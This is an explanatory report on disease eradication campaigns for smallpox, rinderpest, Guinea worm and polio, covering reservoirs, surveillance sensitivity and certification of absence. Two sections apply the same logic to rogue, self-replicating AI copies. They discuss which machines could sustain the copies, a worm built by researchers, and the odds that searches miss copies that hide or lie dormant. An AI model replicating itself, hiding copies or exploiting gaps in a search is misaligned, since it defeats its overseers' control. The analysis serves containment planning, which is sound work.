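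Health minister Karan Singh told India's Parliament in July 1974 that the country had recorded 88,069 smallpox cases in 1973 and 146,034 in the first half of 1974. Better searching probably accounts for part of that rise, but Bihar, the worst-affected state, was also having a severe epidemic. Anyone judging the campaign by reported cases alone might have concluded that its new method was failing.

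Staff therefore measured how quickly they found and stopped outbreaks. They expected no new cases in a village more than 20 days after containment began, a limit that allowed for people who had caught the virus before they were vaccinated. In 1974, 25 to 30 percent of Indian outbreaks had new cases after that limit. Teams had been vaccinating only the patient's household and about 30 neighbouring ones, often during the day when many people were out.

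From the summer of 1974, smallpox teams worked more thoroughly. They listed every resident by name and house before vaccinating anyone, stayed overnight to reach people who had been away, and searched every village within 8 to 10 kilometres of an outbreak. Four guards watched each patient's house in shifts and vaccinated all visitors. By 1975 only 5 percent of outbreaks produced cases after 20 days.

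The campaign also paid people for reporting cases. The reward rose from 50 rupees in early 1974 to 1,000 in July 1975, when some workers in India earned 10 rupees a day or less. At first, health workers did little to publicise the reward because they wanted the money themselves, so the campaign added a second reward for the worker who investigated the report. Even so, house-to-house searches found 62 percent of the outbreaks in India in 1974 and 1975, while reports from the public led to only 8 percent. India's last smallpox patient developed a rash on 24 May 1975, according to Brilliant's *Management of Smallpox Eradication in India*.

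### Coercion

The smallpox campaign sometimes used coercion. Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus* recounts a case the historian Paul Greenough documented, in which health officials and police arrived at a house in Bihar at midnight in 1975, broke down the door, held family members down and vaccinated them. In northern Nigeria, local rulers threatened to fine anyone who refused vaccination.

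Nepali Times describes forced vaccination as uncommon, even in South Asia, but confinement was routine. By the end of 1974, according to The India Forum's *Past and Present*, officials were cordoning off every household, village or neighbourhood in India where they found smallpox. They were supposed to feed the people inside and compensate them for lost wages. Guards nailed shut all but one door of a patient's house.

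If forced vaccination was rare, the smallpox campaign probably didn't depend on it. It is harder to tell whether the campaign could have succeeded without confining patients, because ring vaccination fails if patients leave the ring. But there were gentler ways to keep them there. In Somalia, patients with mild smallpox saw little reason to stay in isolation, but more of them agreed to stay after the campaign began giving every patient new clothes on recovery.

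### The last case, and a comparison with measles

By 1976 smallpox remained only in the Horn of Africa. Teams ended the last Ethiopian outbreak in the Ogaden desert in August, but nomads and refugees from the fighting there had carried the virus into Somalia. More than 3,000 people fell ill before teams contained it. Rewards worked better in Somalia than in India because young nomads went looking for cases, and the public reported 48 percent of outbreaks there in 1977. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, an unvaccinated hospital employee in the port of Merca, on 26 October 1977.

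The West African programme allows an unusually direct comparison for judging how much of this success was luck, because the same teams also vaccinated against measles. By the end of 1972 they had given 28 million doses of measles vaccine in the countries where they eliminated smallpox. Measles fell by about half for one year in cities. In thinly populated areas, the fall lasted two years before measles returned to its previous level.

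The difference was mostly biological. Measles spread much faster, and half of the cases in towns and well-populated rural areas were in children under 15 months. Antibodies from the mother stop the vaccine from working for the first 5 to 12 months of life, so teams that came every two or three years missed most children during the short time when vaccination would have helped. The comparison is imperfect because the planners aimed only to control measles and gave far fewer doses of that vaccine. But extra doses would have had little effect without much more frequent visits, which were too expensive.

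Favourable biology made eradication possible, but achieving it also took money, working vaccine and independent checks on the work. Edward Jenner had demonstrated a smallpox vaccine in the 1790s, yet the global campaign made little progress in its first seven years against the same virus that the intensified campaign later eradicated.

### Rinderpest

One campaign against rinderpest failed and a later one succeeded, so the two can be compared. The virus is closely related to measles. Besides cattle and buffalo, it infected yaks, pigs and giraffes, according to *Transboundary Animal Diseases, an Overview of 17 Diseases*, and it caused famines by killing the animals that people relied on for meat, milk and ploughing.

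From the early 1960s to the mid-1970s, African governments vaccinated cattle against rinderpest in a joint campaign called Joint Project 15 (JP15). The campaign reduced the disease to a few pockets, mostly in nomadic herds. Once rinderpest seemed to be gone from most countries, governments let vaccination and surveillance lapse. In the 1980s the virus spread from these pockets and caused a major epidemic across much of Africa.

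JP15 made other mistakes besides stopping early. *Strategies for the Global Eradication of Peste des Petits Ruminants* includes the criticism that the campaign did too little to persuade cattle keepers that vaccination was worthwhile. The paper also reports an argument that weak vaccination can be worse than none. Few animals in a partly immune herd fall ill, so the virus can circulate unnoticed.

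The next campaign again began with mass vaccination. This worked in many countries but not in Ethiopia, Uganda or Sudan, where herders moved with their animals and governments had little money. *A Novel Integrated and Labile eHealth System for Monitoring Dog Rabies Vaccination* describes how these countries switched from vaccinating all cattle to concentrating on the communities with infected herds. They then eliminated the disease within a few years. Foege had proposed the same change of strategy for smallpox. For rinderpest, it depended on herders reporting where the infection was.

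A rinderpest vaccine that survived without refrigeration became available in the 1990s, and *A randomized controlled trial of the effectiveness of a community-based rabies vaccination* calls it critical to eradication. *Human and Animal Vaccination Delivery to Remote Nomadic Families, Chad* reports that even with this vaccine, remoteness, political crises and insecurity delayed success. Part of the solution was to train herders as community animal health workers, because they knew where the herds were and could carry the vaccine on foot into areas that government vets could not safely enter.

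Wild animals could have undone this work. The Chad article lists wildlife, along with nomadic herds, among the places where the virus persisted between epidemics. Campaigns vaccinated cattle but not wild buffalo and antelope, yet the virus disappeared from the wild herds too. This suggests that wild animals were not a maintenance population, meaning one large and connected enough to keep an infection going by itself. Infected animals either died or became immune for life, so the virus needed a constant supply of new hosts. Wild herds were too small and scattered to sustain it without repeated infection from cattle.

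The last known rinderpest outbreak, in 2001, was among wild buffalo in Kenya, and it died out. *The Story behind COVID-19* records that the World Organisation for Animal Health's 2011 declaration of eradication covered wild species such as buffalo, antelope and warthogs as well as livestock.

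## Yellow fever and Guinea worm: hosts outside the campaign's reach

Rinderpest died out in wild buffalo once cattle stopped infecting them. Yellow fever could not be eradicated this way because it persisted in forest animals that no campaign could treat and kept spreading from them to people. The Guinea worm campaign found a similar problem in dogs after it had prevented more than 99 percent of human cases.

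### Yellow fever in the forest

When the campaign against yellow fever began in 1915, its planners believed that people were the virus's only hosts and that its only important carrier was *Aedes aegypti*, a mosquito that breeds in water jars and cisterns around houses. Survivors are immune for life, so the virus soon runs out of people to infect in a small town. The planners concluded that it could persist only in large cities, where births and new arrivals kept adding people who weren't immune, and that clearing the mosquitoes from those few cities would end the disease everywhere.

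Mosquito control ended epidemics in several cities. But in 1932 Fred Soper of the Rockefeller Foundation, the American charity behind the campaign, investigated an outbreak in a rural Brazilian valley that had no *Aedes aegypti*. He and others later established that forest mosquitoes were spreading the virus among monkeys and sometimes to people working nearby, who could carry it to a town. Nobody could vaccinate the monkeys or remove the mosquitoes from the forest, so health authorities gave up on eradication and concentrated on protecting people. A vaccine developed in the 1930s made that much easier, but vaccination has had to continue ever since.

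### What counts as a reservoir

The monkeys and forest mosquitoes together form a reservoir. *Identifying Reservoirs of Infection* (Haydon et al., 2002) defines a reservoir as one or more connected populations or environments where a pathogen can persist permanently and from which it reaches a target population. The target is whichever population people want to protect, so the same animals can be a reservoir for one species and not for another. For example, a strain of rabies circulates among spotted hyenas in the Serengeti, but the hyenas count as a reservoir only if that strain causes disease in another species.

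Whether an infection can persist in a population depends partly on the population's size. The critical community size is the smallest closed population in which a pathogen can persist indefinitely. In a smaller population, the infection often dies out by chance when the last few infected hosts recover or die before infecting others. A population above the critical size is a maintenance population. A source population infects the target population directly, but need not be able to sustain the infection itself. For example, foot-and-mouth disease persists in African buffalo, but infected impala may be an important source of infection for cattle.

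A campaign can fail to notice a reservoir until late, because it matters little while the target population sustains the infection itself. In many parts of Africa, unvaccinated cattle sustain foot-and-mouth disease on their own. According to Haydon and colleagues, the buffalo reservoir generally becomes important only after vaccination has stopped the spread among cattle.

Several populations can also sustain an infection together when none of them could do so alone. Imagine two animal populations, X and Y, where only Y has contact with people:

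X ⇄ Y → people

Suppose each infected animal causes an average of 0.6 new infections in its own population and, if the two populations are connected, 0.5 in the other. If X starts with 100 cases and the infection can't spread to Y, the next rounds bring 60 cases, then 36, then 22, and the infection dies out. If the populations are connected, the first 100 cases lead to 60 in X and 50 in Y, or 110 in total. The next two rounds bring 121 and 133 cases, and Y keeps infecting people.

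Clearing the infection from X would therefore protect people, even though no animal in X has ever infected a person. Separating X from Y would also protect them. Haydon and colleagues compare this structure to that of some infections carried by vectors such as mosquitoes. But clearing X would not be enough if a third population could maintain the infection by itself and had contact with people.

Researchers disagree about which populations the word "reservoir" should cover. *Bridge hosts, a missing link for disease ecology in multi-host systems* argues for excluding source populations that don't help maintain the infection, because these populations need different control measures. Haydon and colleagues include them because they can be a major route of infection to the target population. Under either definition, a campaign has to know which populations sustain the infection and which only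 pass it on.

### Telling a reservoir from spillover

Finding an infected animal does not establish that its species is a reservoir. The animal might have caught the infection from people, or from another species that occasionally passes it on. *Disease reservoirs* requires that a reservoir population maintain the pathogen and that the pathogen have a feasible route from there to the target population.

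Antibody surveys alone meet neither requirement. If many animals have antibodies, the cause might be a single recent outbreak. If few do, the infection might be rare, or it might kill most of the animals that catch it. Finding the pathogen can also mislead. In the 1950s, researchers isolated the parasite that causes Rhodesian sleeping sickness from a single bushbuck, a type of antelope. This led people to assume that wildlife was the main source, and to cull it widely. Researchers did not identify cattle as reservoir hosts until 1966, and control programmes later turned to treating cattle with drugs.

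Genetic comparison is more informative, because closely matching strains in two populations suggest that the infection passes between them. The most decisive test is to isolate the target population from all others. If a recurring infection then disappears for good, it was coming from outside. Complete isolation is rarely possible, but a control programme can serve as a partial test. In Zimbabwe, where jackals accounted for more than a quarter of confirmed animal rabies cases, researchers disagreed about whether jackals could sustain the disease without dogs. Haydon and colleagues proposed vaccinating dogs on a large scale and seeing whether rabies persisted in jackals.

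### Clear it, cut the link, or protect the target

Haydon and colleagues describe three ways to respond to a reservoir, each of which requires a different amount of knowledge:

- **Protect the target.** Vaccinating people against yellow fever works without any knowledge of which forest animals carry it.
- **Cut the link.** Fences that keep wild animals away from cattle can block foot-and-mouth disease, but only if the campaign knows which animals are infecting the cattle.
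- **Clear the reservoir.** Culling, vaccinating or treating the animals requires knowing which populations sustain the infection, since work on the others would probably be wasted.

Eradication requires clearing the reservoir. Protecting the target population or blocking transmission from the reservoir can achieve elimination, but those measures have to continue for as long as the reservoir exists.

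### Which machines could keep AI copies going

The same test applies to computers by analogy. A group of machines could sustain a population of rogue AI copies if the machines could run the model, copies could spread between them, and there were enough machines for new copies to start at least as fast as people shut old ones down. No experiment has measured how many machines that would take. The following table is inferred from the replication tests by Air, Guan, Zhou and their colleagues.

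| Machines | Could they keep copies going by themselves? | Available responses |
|---|---|---|
| Servers with data-centre GPUs | Yes, if enough of them are reachable and poorly secured | Clear them, since there are relatively few and their operators can inspect them and shut them down |
| Office computers without a suitable GPU | No, they need another machine to run the model | Cut the link by blocking their traffic to that machine |
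| Household devices such as television boxes | Unproven: small models run on them very slowly, and no test has shown such a model spreading copies of itself | Clearing them would depend on millions of owners, so internet providers would have to block traffic between them or others would have to secure the machines at risk |
| Disks, backups and public model hubs | No, they only store the weights | Delete the files where someone can find them; otherwise restrict access to GPUs and secure the machines at risk |

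In the case of the worm that Guan and colleagues built, the office computers resemble population Y and the GPU machines resemble population X. An infected office computer could attack a hospital's network directly, but clearing the GPU machines it depends on would be enough to stop it.

Storage is harder to classify because a disk can preserve weights for years, but it is part of the reservoir only if someone or something restarts copies from it. A small outbreak might die out by chance, for example if the owners of the last few infected machines happened to reinstall them, but a single stored copy could start the population again. If a network kept being reinfected after a clean-up, its operators could disconnect it from the internet, as in the isolation test. If reinfection continued, the source would be inside the network.

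### Guinea worm in people and dogs

The Guinea worm campaign is trying to clear a reservoir it discovered 26 years after the World Health Assembly first called for the disease's elimination. People catch the parasite by drinking water that contains infected water fleas. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long emerges through a painful blister, usually on a leg or foot. Many patients put the limb in water to ease the burning, and the worm then releases larvae that infect more water fleas.

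There is no vaccine or medicine for Guinea worm, but people can break its cycle by straining the water fleas out of drinking water with a cloth and by staying out of ponds until an emerging worm has gone. *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)*, by Hopkins, Weiss and colleagues, reports that human cases fell from an estimated 3.5 million in 1986 to 14 in 2023. The 1986 figure is much higher than the counts of nearly a million a year in the late 1980s because it allows for unreported cases.

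Chad's programme discovered Guinea worm infections in dogs in 2012, according to the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #323* (2025). The Carter Center, a charity founded by former US president Jimmy Carter, leads the international campaign. The worm in dogs is the same species that infects people. Dogs catch it from unsafe water or from raw fish and fish guts, and they contaminate ponds when their worms emerge.

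The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #330* (2026) gives the final counts for 2025. The figures for 2024 come from Hopkins and colleagues.

| Country | Human cases, 2025 | Infected animals, 2024 | Infected animals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | 0 | 310 | 445 |
| Chad | 4 | 281 | 146 |
| Angola | 0 | 39 | 70 |
| Mali | 0 | 28 | 17 |
| South Sudan | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Ethiopia | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **664** | **684** |

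Ten human cases is the lowest annual total on record, but the number of infected animals rose slightly. Dogs made up 91 percent of the infected animals. Genetic studies indicate that every affected country is missing some infections, so the true number is higher. The table also excludes animals whose worms had not yet emerged, including 13 wild animals in South Sudan in 2025.

Angola provides good evidence that dogs can sustain the infection without people. The country has reported no human case since 2020, yet its count of infected dogs rose to 70 in 2025. Worms emerge within about 14 months of infection, so people infected in 2020 could not have caused the recent dog infections directly. Angola could have missed some human cases, but probably not enough to explain so many infected dogs. Genetic evidence also supports transmission from animals to people. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm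 Wrap-Up #331* (2026) reports that worms from people, dogs and cats along the Chad-Cameroon border belong to a single population.

The main suspected hosts in Ethiopia are baboons, which, according to Hopkins and colleagues, appear to be sustaining transmission there. The country has found no infected dog since August 2023. On most of the commercial farms, baboons and labourers use the same ponds, and about a third of the daily workers do not filter their water. The role of wildlife in South Sudan is less clear. Wild cats and genets (small, slender carnivores) carry the worm there, but their worms do not form a separate genetic lineage, and the animals live mostly near people. They might help maintain the infection, or they might only be catching it from the same water and fish as dogs.

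### Tethering dogs and treating water

Since 2018 the campaign has recommended tethering all dogs in high-risk villages during the peak season. A tethered dog cannot easily eat discarded fish or drink from a contaminated pond, and if it already has a worm, it cannot wade in and release larvae. Villagers also bury fish waste, and health workers treat ponds with temephos, a pesticide that kills the water fleas. Dogs do not infect one another directly, so these measures can clear the reservoir by breaking the cycle between dogs and water, without culling or treating the dogs.

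In 2025 Chad's programme tethered animals in 777 villages and treated the water in 638. It also paid people who reported infections, up to about $89 for a human case and $18 for an animal. National programmes across all the affected countries investigated more than a million reports that year, nearly all within 24 hours, according to the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026).

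The results suggest that the reservoir can shrink a great deal. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #327* (2026) reports that since 2020 infections have fallen 92 percent in Chad's dogs and 76 percent in Ethiopia's baboons. But tethering is not practical everywhere. Flooding prevented it in parts of Cameroon, and South Sudan's programme tethers only dogs with signs of infection. In Mali, traders transport dogs to sell as meat, which can spread the worm to new places. Insecurity there also kept health workers out of about a quarter of affected localities in 2025.

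Cameroon had been free of Guinea worm for more than twenty years before infected dogs from Chad brought it back in 2019. Its programme was slow to respond, and by 2025 the country had nearly two-thirds of the world's known infections, all in 19 villages of one district. The programme then stepped up its work there, and from January to April 2026 it found 88 infected animals, down from 250 in the same months of 2025. Because worms emerge only after a delay, the previous year's measures could plausibly have caused much of this fall.

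Progress can also reverse locally. In Chad's Moyen-Chari province, Guinea worm infections in animals fell from 873 in 2019 to 26 in 2025, but Alwihda Info's *Tchad : ver de Guinée au Moyen-Chari* (2026) reports 32 by late November 2026. The province's health chief was also concerned that owners and health workers were isolating too few infected animals.

Only one person worldwide, a 29-year-old man in Ethiopia, had a confirmed case of Guinea worm in the first four months of 2026. This does not yet show improvement, because the same months of 2025 also had only one case, and that year's other nine came between June and September.

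### The moving deadline

In 1991 the World Health Assembly set the end of 1995 as the deadline for eradicating Guinea worm. The deadline has since moved four times, to 2009, 2015, 2020 and 2030. KBC's *WHO warns funding cuts threaten gains against neglected tropical diseases* confirms that 2030 is still WHO's goal. WHO also made the goal stricter in 2023 by adding animals to its definition of eradication, which now requires at least three consecutive years without a worm emerging from any person or animal.

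To meet that condition by the end of 2030, the last worm would have to emerge by the end of 2027. Moyen-Chari's government has set 2027 as its target for reaching zero, which leaves no room for another delay. WHO's *Dracunculiasis eradication*, its review of 2025, says the goal "still feels some distance away". Even countries without known infections can hold up the final declaration, because WHO has to certify them too. Sudan has had no confirmed local case since 2002, but insecurity has prevented its certification.

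## Polio: silent infection, sewage testing and proof of absence

Smallpox patients had a rash, and an emerging Guinea worm is hard to overlook, so both campaigns could find cases by asking villagers. Most people infected with poliovirus have no recognisable symptoms, but they shed the virus in their stools and can infect others. These silent infections make it hard to find the last chains of transmission and to know when none are left.

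### How much paralysis misses

Polio campaigns find the virus mainly through the few people it paralyses. Duintjer Tebbens, Kalkowska and Thompson (2019), in *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication*, give the average for people without immunity as about 1 paralysis in 200 infections for type 1, the only wild type still circulating. If each infection has a 1 in 200 chance of causing paralysis, the chance that n infections cause none is (1 − 1/200)ⁿ. The other two types are even quieter:

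| Wild virus | Infections per paralysis | Chance of no paralysis in 100 infections | Chance of no paralysis in 1,000 infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 200 | 61% | 0.7% |
| Type 2 | 2,000 | 95% | 61% |
| Type 3 | 1,000 | 90% | 37% |

Anyone who only counts paralysed children is therefore more likely than not to miss a type 1 outbreak of 100 infections. Vaccination makes outbreaks harder to detect because it reduces the number of infections, so the gaps between paralytic cases grow longer as a campaign gets closer to its goal. The injected vaccine also protects people from paralysis without reliably stopping them from carrying the virus.

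### Searching for paralysed children

Health workers look for acute flaccid paralysis (AFP), a sudden limp weakness, from any cause in children under 15. They send stool samples to a laboratory without waiting for a doctor to diagnose polio. In Pakistan, according to *Understanding barriers to stool adequacy*, surveillance staff regularly visit selected hospitals and clinics and check patient registers for unreported cases. Any health worker or community member can also report a case.

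*Progress toward poliomyelitis eradication* (Whitmire, Wadood and colleagues, 2026) describes two quality targets for this work. The first is to find at least two cases of non-polio AFP a year for every 100,000 children under 15. Other illnesses cause paralysis even where there is no polio, so a district that reports almost no cases is probably not looking for them. The second is to collect adequate stool samples from at least 80 percent of patients. That means two samples, taken at least 24 hours apart and within 14 days of the start of paralysis, that reach an accredited laboratory in good condition.

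In 2024, 25 of the 28 countries at high risk of polio met both targets nationally, but only 389 of their 499 provinces or equivalent areas did, and the virus can persist in a single neglected province. This surveillance takes considerable work. Nigeria recorded 14,663 cases of AFP that year, of which 98 were polio, all caused by virus descended from the oral vaccine.

### Testing sewage

Sewage testing can find poliovirus even when no child has been paralysed, because people with silent infections shed it too. Workers collect raw sewage from a treatment works or an open drain, typically once or twice a month. A laboratory concentrates the sample, adds it to living cells in which poliovirus can grow, and determines whether any virus that grows is wild or comes from a vaccine.

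The campaign checks sewage testing, as it does AFP surveillance, by counting something that should be present even where there is no polio. Human sewage usually contains other enteroviruses, the group of gut viruses that includes poliovirus. A site should find some in more than half of its samples, and a site that rarely does would probably miss poliovirus too. Sewage testing falls short of its target more often than AFP surveillance does. Whitmire and colleagues report that only 10 of the 28 high-risk countries had enough sites that met this standard in 2024.

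Sewage sampling sites that work well detect a great deal of virus. From 2011 to 2013, Pakistan obtained 761 wild virus isolates from sewage and 366 from patients with AFP and their contacts, according to *The role of supplementary environmental surveillance to complement acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*. These totals don't directly measure sensitivity, because one batch of sewage could yield up to six different isolates.

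The main limitation of sewage testing is that a sample contains virus only from people whose waste drains to that site. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely sewage testing in Nigeria between 2014 and 2016 was to detect the virus within a month if 1 in 100,000 people in a district carried it. The average probability was 96 percent in districts where sites covered more than a tenth of the population. Across all districts it was 2.6 percent, because most people lived nowhere near a site. Homes with proper sewers also tend to be richer and at lower risk of polio, so the easiest places to sample are often not where the virus is.

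### Genetic evidence of missed transmission

Laboratories also sequence part of the genome of each poliovirus they find, usually a stretch of 906 genetic letters called VP1. *The role of genetic sequencing and analysis in the polio eradication programme* puts its rate of change at about 1 percent a year, or roughly nine letters. These changes build up steadily enough to act as a clock. If a new virus differs from its closest known relative by only two or three letters, the campaign has been following that chain of infections closely. A difference of 14 letters, or 1.5 percent, means that the virus has been spreading for about a year and a half without anyone sampling it, and the campaign treats this as a sign of a surveillance gap. Viruses with no close known relative are called orphans.

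A district can meet its quality targets and still miss an isolated community, but this evidence can reveal the gap, because a virus from that community will carry a record of its undetected spread whenever it turns up.

### Israel in 2013, London and New York in 2022

Israel had been free of wild polio transmission since 1988. On 28 May 2013 its laboratory found wild type 1 virus in sewage from Rahat, a Bedouin town in the south. Workers had collected the sample seven weeks earlier, on 9 April. *Modeling the spread of polio in an IPV-vaccinated population* reports that older samples showed the virus had been in the country since February. Genetic comparison traced the virus to Pakistan and found close relatives in sewage from Cairo. By September, laboratories had found it in 87 of 220 samples from across Israel.

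Nobody was paralysed. Between 90 and 95 percent of people in the southern district were vaccinated, but Israel had switched entirely to the injected vaccine in 2004, and *Lessons learned from the 2009–2010 H1N1 outbreak* attributes the silent spread to that switch. *Environmental Surveillance for Poliovirus and Other Enteroviruses* cites an estimate that AFP surveillance in this outbreak could detect only 1 infection in 7,000. At that rate, there would be an 87 percent chance of detecting no cases among 1,000 infections.

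Israel responded by giving children the oral vaccine, which protects the intestines better, and by testing sewage weekly instead of monthly at sites that eventually covered up to 80 percent of the population. Every site was negative by August 2014, according to *Vaccination uptake and income inequalities within a mass vaccination campaign*. WHO again recognised Israel as polio-free in April 2015. Without sewage testing, the country would have had no reason to respond until the virus paralysed someone.

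That happened in New York State in 2022, when a type 2 virus paralysed an unvaccinated young man in Rockland County. The virus descended from the oral vaccine, whose weakened strains can mutate until they cause paralysis again. Local authorities had been collecting sewage to track Covid-19, but laboratories tested the stored samples for polio only after he was paralysed. They found the virus in samples taken before he fell ill. In London, routine sewage testing found a related virus early that year. Health authorities there offered children extra vaccine doses without waiting for a case, and none followed. *Emergence of genetically linked vaccine-originated poliovirus type 2* reports that linked viruses also appeared in sewage from three separate parts of the Jerusalem area between April and July.

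### Three years without a case

Independent committees certify that polio is gone based on searches that find no virus. *National, Regional and Global Certification Bodies for Polio Eradication* (Datta, Tangermann and colleagues, 2017) describes three levels of review. A national committee reviews a country's evidence on immunity, surveillance and laboratories, a regional commission judges each WHO region as a whole, and a global commission decides on eradication. A region becomes eligible for certification after at least three years in which sufficiently sensitive surveillance finds no wild virus, according to *Possible Eradication of Wild Poliovirus Type 3* (Kew, Cochi and colleagues, 2014). The Americas were the first region to qualify, in 1994.

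A simulation by Eichner and Dietz (1996), in *Eradication of Poliomyelitis*, supports the three-year minimum. They modelled the random spread of poliovirus in a population of 200,000 and checked whether silent infections were still present after case-free periods of different lengths. After two years without a paralytic case, the chance that the virus was still circulating could be as high as 38 percent. It took more than three years for that chance to fall below 5 percent, and after five years it was between 0.1 and 1 percent.

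But the simulation assumed that surveillance would catch every paralytic case. Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues varied the detection rate in a model of small, completely isolated communities with no vaccination. If surveillance caught every case, about two and a half years without a detected case was enough for 95 percent confidence that the virus had stopped circulating. If it caught only one in ten, the wait rose to as much as nine years.

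The most dangerous size for such a community was 20,000 to 30,000 people, because the virus can persist there for years while causing very few cases. In 34 percent of simulations with 20,000 people, it lasted at least ten years. In a much smaller community, the virus soon runs out of people to infect. Among 1,000 people, it never lasted longer than 16 months in 10,000 simulations. A much larger community has paralytic cases often enough that even poor surveillance soon detects one.

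Real communities are rarely so isolated, and Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues found that seasonal swings in transmission made the virus die out sooner. Researchers have also disagreed about how small a community can be and still have polio circulate undetected for years. A 2017 modelling study by Vallejo and others reported gaps of more than five years between cases in populations of 10,000 or fewer. Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues found errors in that model, and their reanalysis gave results in line with earlier work. They conclude that three years is long enough where surveillance is good everywhere.

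### Borno, 2016

Surveillance was weak in parts of north-eastern Nigeria. In 2015, a year after the country's last known case of wild polio, WHO removed Nigeria from its list of endemic countries. Removal required less than certification, which would have taken at least two more years. On 10 August 2016 Nigeria reported two children with wild polio in the state of Borno, and two more cases followed in September.

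The four viruses were only distantly related to one another. *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas* (Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues, 2017) reports that their closest known relative dated from 2013, so the virus had been spreading undetected in Borno for about three years rather than returning from abroad. An armed insurgency had made roughly half of the state's settlements inaccessible, and no polio work took place in areas the insurgents held. All four cases were found in places health workers could reach, but the families of at least two of the children had recently left inaccessible areas.

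The standard quality targets had given little warning, because a rate averaged over a district can look excellent while one part of it reports nothing. Most Nigerian districts reported far more AFP than the target required, many ten times as much. The genetic evidence was less reassuring. *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication*, a review of Nigeria's programme up to September 2014, counted the viruses that differed by at least 1.5 percent from any known relative. They made up 10 of the 103 sequenced in 2012, 10 of 53 in 2013, and 2 of 6 in 2014. Six viruses are too few to establish a trend, but they show that even when Nigeria had almost no cases left, some came from chains of transmission that nobody had been following.

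A statistical forecast was also too confident. Using data up to March 2015, it gave an 84 percent probability that Nigeria had eliminated wild type 1 poliovirus, which was reasonable. But it also gave a probability of more than 99 percent that, if the virus remained, a case would appear by the end of 2015. The virus did remain, and the next known case began in July 2016.

### How silence adds up to evidence

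Nightingale and colleagues later reconstructed how confident Nigeria should have been. For each district and month, they multiplied the probabilities of all the steps between an infection and its detection. AFP surveillance detects an infection only if the infected child becomes paralysed (0.5 percent), someone reports it (about 90 percent), health workers collect adequate samples, and the laboratory detects the virus in them (97 percent). All of this happens for only about 0.4 percent of infections. The calculation for sewage is similar, but starts with the probability that the infected person lives near a sampling site.

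They added up the districts and estimated that from 2014 to 2016 Nigeria had a 5 to 9 percent chance each month of detecting the virus if it was circulating at a low level in one district. One month without a detection is therefore weak evidence that the virus is gone, but the evidence accumulates. Suppose the odds that the virus is still present start at 1 to 1 and the monthly chance of detection is 7 percent. Each month without a detection multiplies the odds by 0.93. After 23 such months the odds are 0.93²³, or 0.19 to 1, so the probability that the virus is gone is 84 percent.

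The full calculation, which allows for imported virus and for differences between districts, gave an 85 percent probability that the virus was gone in July 2016, when it was in fact still present. For August 2020, when the African region was certified free of wild polio after four more years without a detected case, the probability was 98 percent.

These two results match what happened, but they are a limited test because Nightingale and colleagues already knew both outcomes and the results depend on their assumptions. If they had asked how likely surveillance was to detect 1 infection in 10,000 people instead of 1 in 100,000, the model would have shown high confidence by mid-2015, when the virus was still circulating.

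They also treated AFP surveillance and sewage testing as independent, assuming that a failure of one made a failure of the other no more likely. But insecurity can stop both at once, as it did in parts of Borno. When both miss the same places, they provide less evidence of absence than multiplying their chances of failure suggests. Nightingale and colleagues found a weak correlation between the two systems and judged that allowing for it would lengthen the wait only slightly.

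### The same calculation for AI copies

A search for rogue AI copies would involve similar arithmetic. Nobody has measured how thorough such a search could be, so the numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose that a search reaches 99 percent of the machines that could hold a copy and finds 95 percent of the copies on them. Its chance of finding any particular copy is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94 percent. The chance of finding all of n copies is 0.9405ⁿ, which falls quickly as n grows:

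| Search | Chance of finding all of 10 copies | Chance of finding all of 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 54% | 0.2% |
| One search that finds every copy on the machines it reaches | 90% | 37% |
| Two searches that cannot reach the same 1% of machines | 88% | 28% |
| Two fully independent searches | 97% | 70% |

With 100 copies, a single search would miss about six on average. Better detection cannot find copies on machines that the search never reaches, and repeating the search helps much less if it misses the same machines each time. A country that refused to take part would create such a gap, much like the closed districts of Borno.

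The calculation's assumptions bias it in different directions. Treating the copies as independent may understate the chance that a single search finds them all. If all 100 copies were on one company's network, and the search either cleared that network completely or missed it, that chance would be 94 percent. Treating repeated searches as independent overstates how effective they are.

The calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that copies don't hide. If each copy had a 10 percent chance of being on the 1 percent of machines out of reach, the chance of finding all 10 copies would fall from 54 to 21 percent. It is also optimistic to assume that no copy spreads during the search and that a dormant copy is as easy to find as a running one.

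Polio campaigns have succeeded in most of the world while finding only a tiny fraction of infections, so a search doesn't always have to be complete. But almost everyone who catches polio clears the virus within weeks, and a chain of infections ends by itself if enough of the people around it are immune. A stored AI copy would not disappear on its own, so missing a few copies would leave a more lasting problem than missing a few polio infections.

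### When to stop waiting

Each additional year without detecting the virus adds confidence that it is gone, but in the meantime countries have to keep paying for surveillance and using the oral vaccine, which occasionally paralyses children. Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues argue that health authorities who are sure they could contain an outbreak should accept less certainty and certify sooner. Nightingale and colleagues warn that a premature declaration could set the campaign back by decades. Which of them is right for a given virus depends largely on how quickly anyone would notice its return, and surveillance is weakest where polio is most likely to survive.

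In practice, the global commission has waited much longer than three years. It declared wild type 3 eradicated seven years after the last case, and type 2 sixteen years after. The type 2 declaration in 2015 cleared the way for more than 150 countries to stop using live type 2 vaccine the following spring.

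## Polio: outbreaks from the vaccine and areas closed to vaccinators

Since 2023, every polio outbreak outside Afghanistan and Pakistan has come from the weakened live virus in the oral vaccine. WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026) lists 246 vaccine-derived cases for 2025, nearly five times the 52 caused by wild virus. The wild virus survives mainly where vaccinators cannot go from house to house or where families turn them away.

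### How the vaccine virus regains its strength

The strains in the oral vaccine multiply well in the gut but poorly in nerve cells, so they immunise the intestine and very rarely cause paralysis. The vaccine is also cheap, and a volunteer can give it as two drops on the tongue. An outbreak can develop from it in four steps:

1. A vaccinated child sheds the vaccine virus in stools for several weeks, and other children swallow it. Where most children are vaccinated, the virus soon runs out of people to infect. Its spread can even be useful, because it immunises some children whom the campaign missed.
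2. The virus makes errors when it copies its genome. Only a few mutations keep the strain weak, and viruses that lose them multiply better in the gut, so they often take over within weeks.
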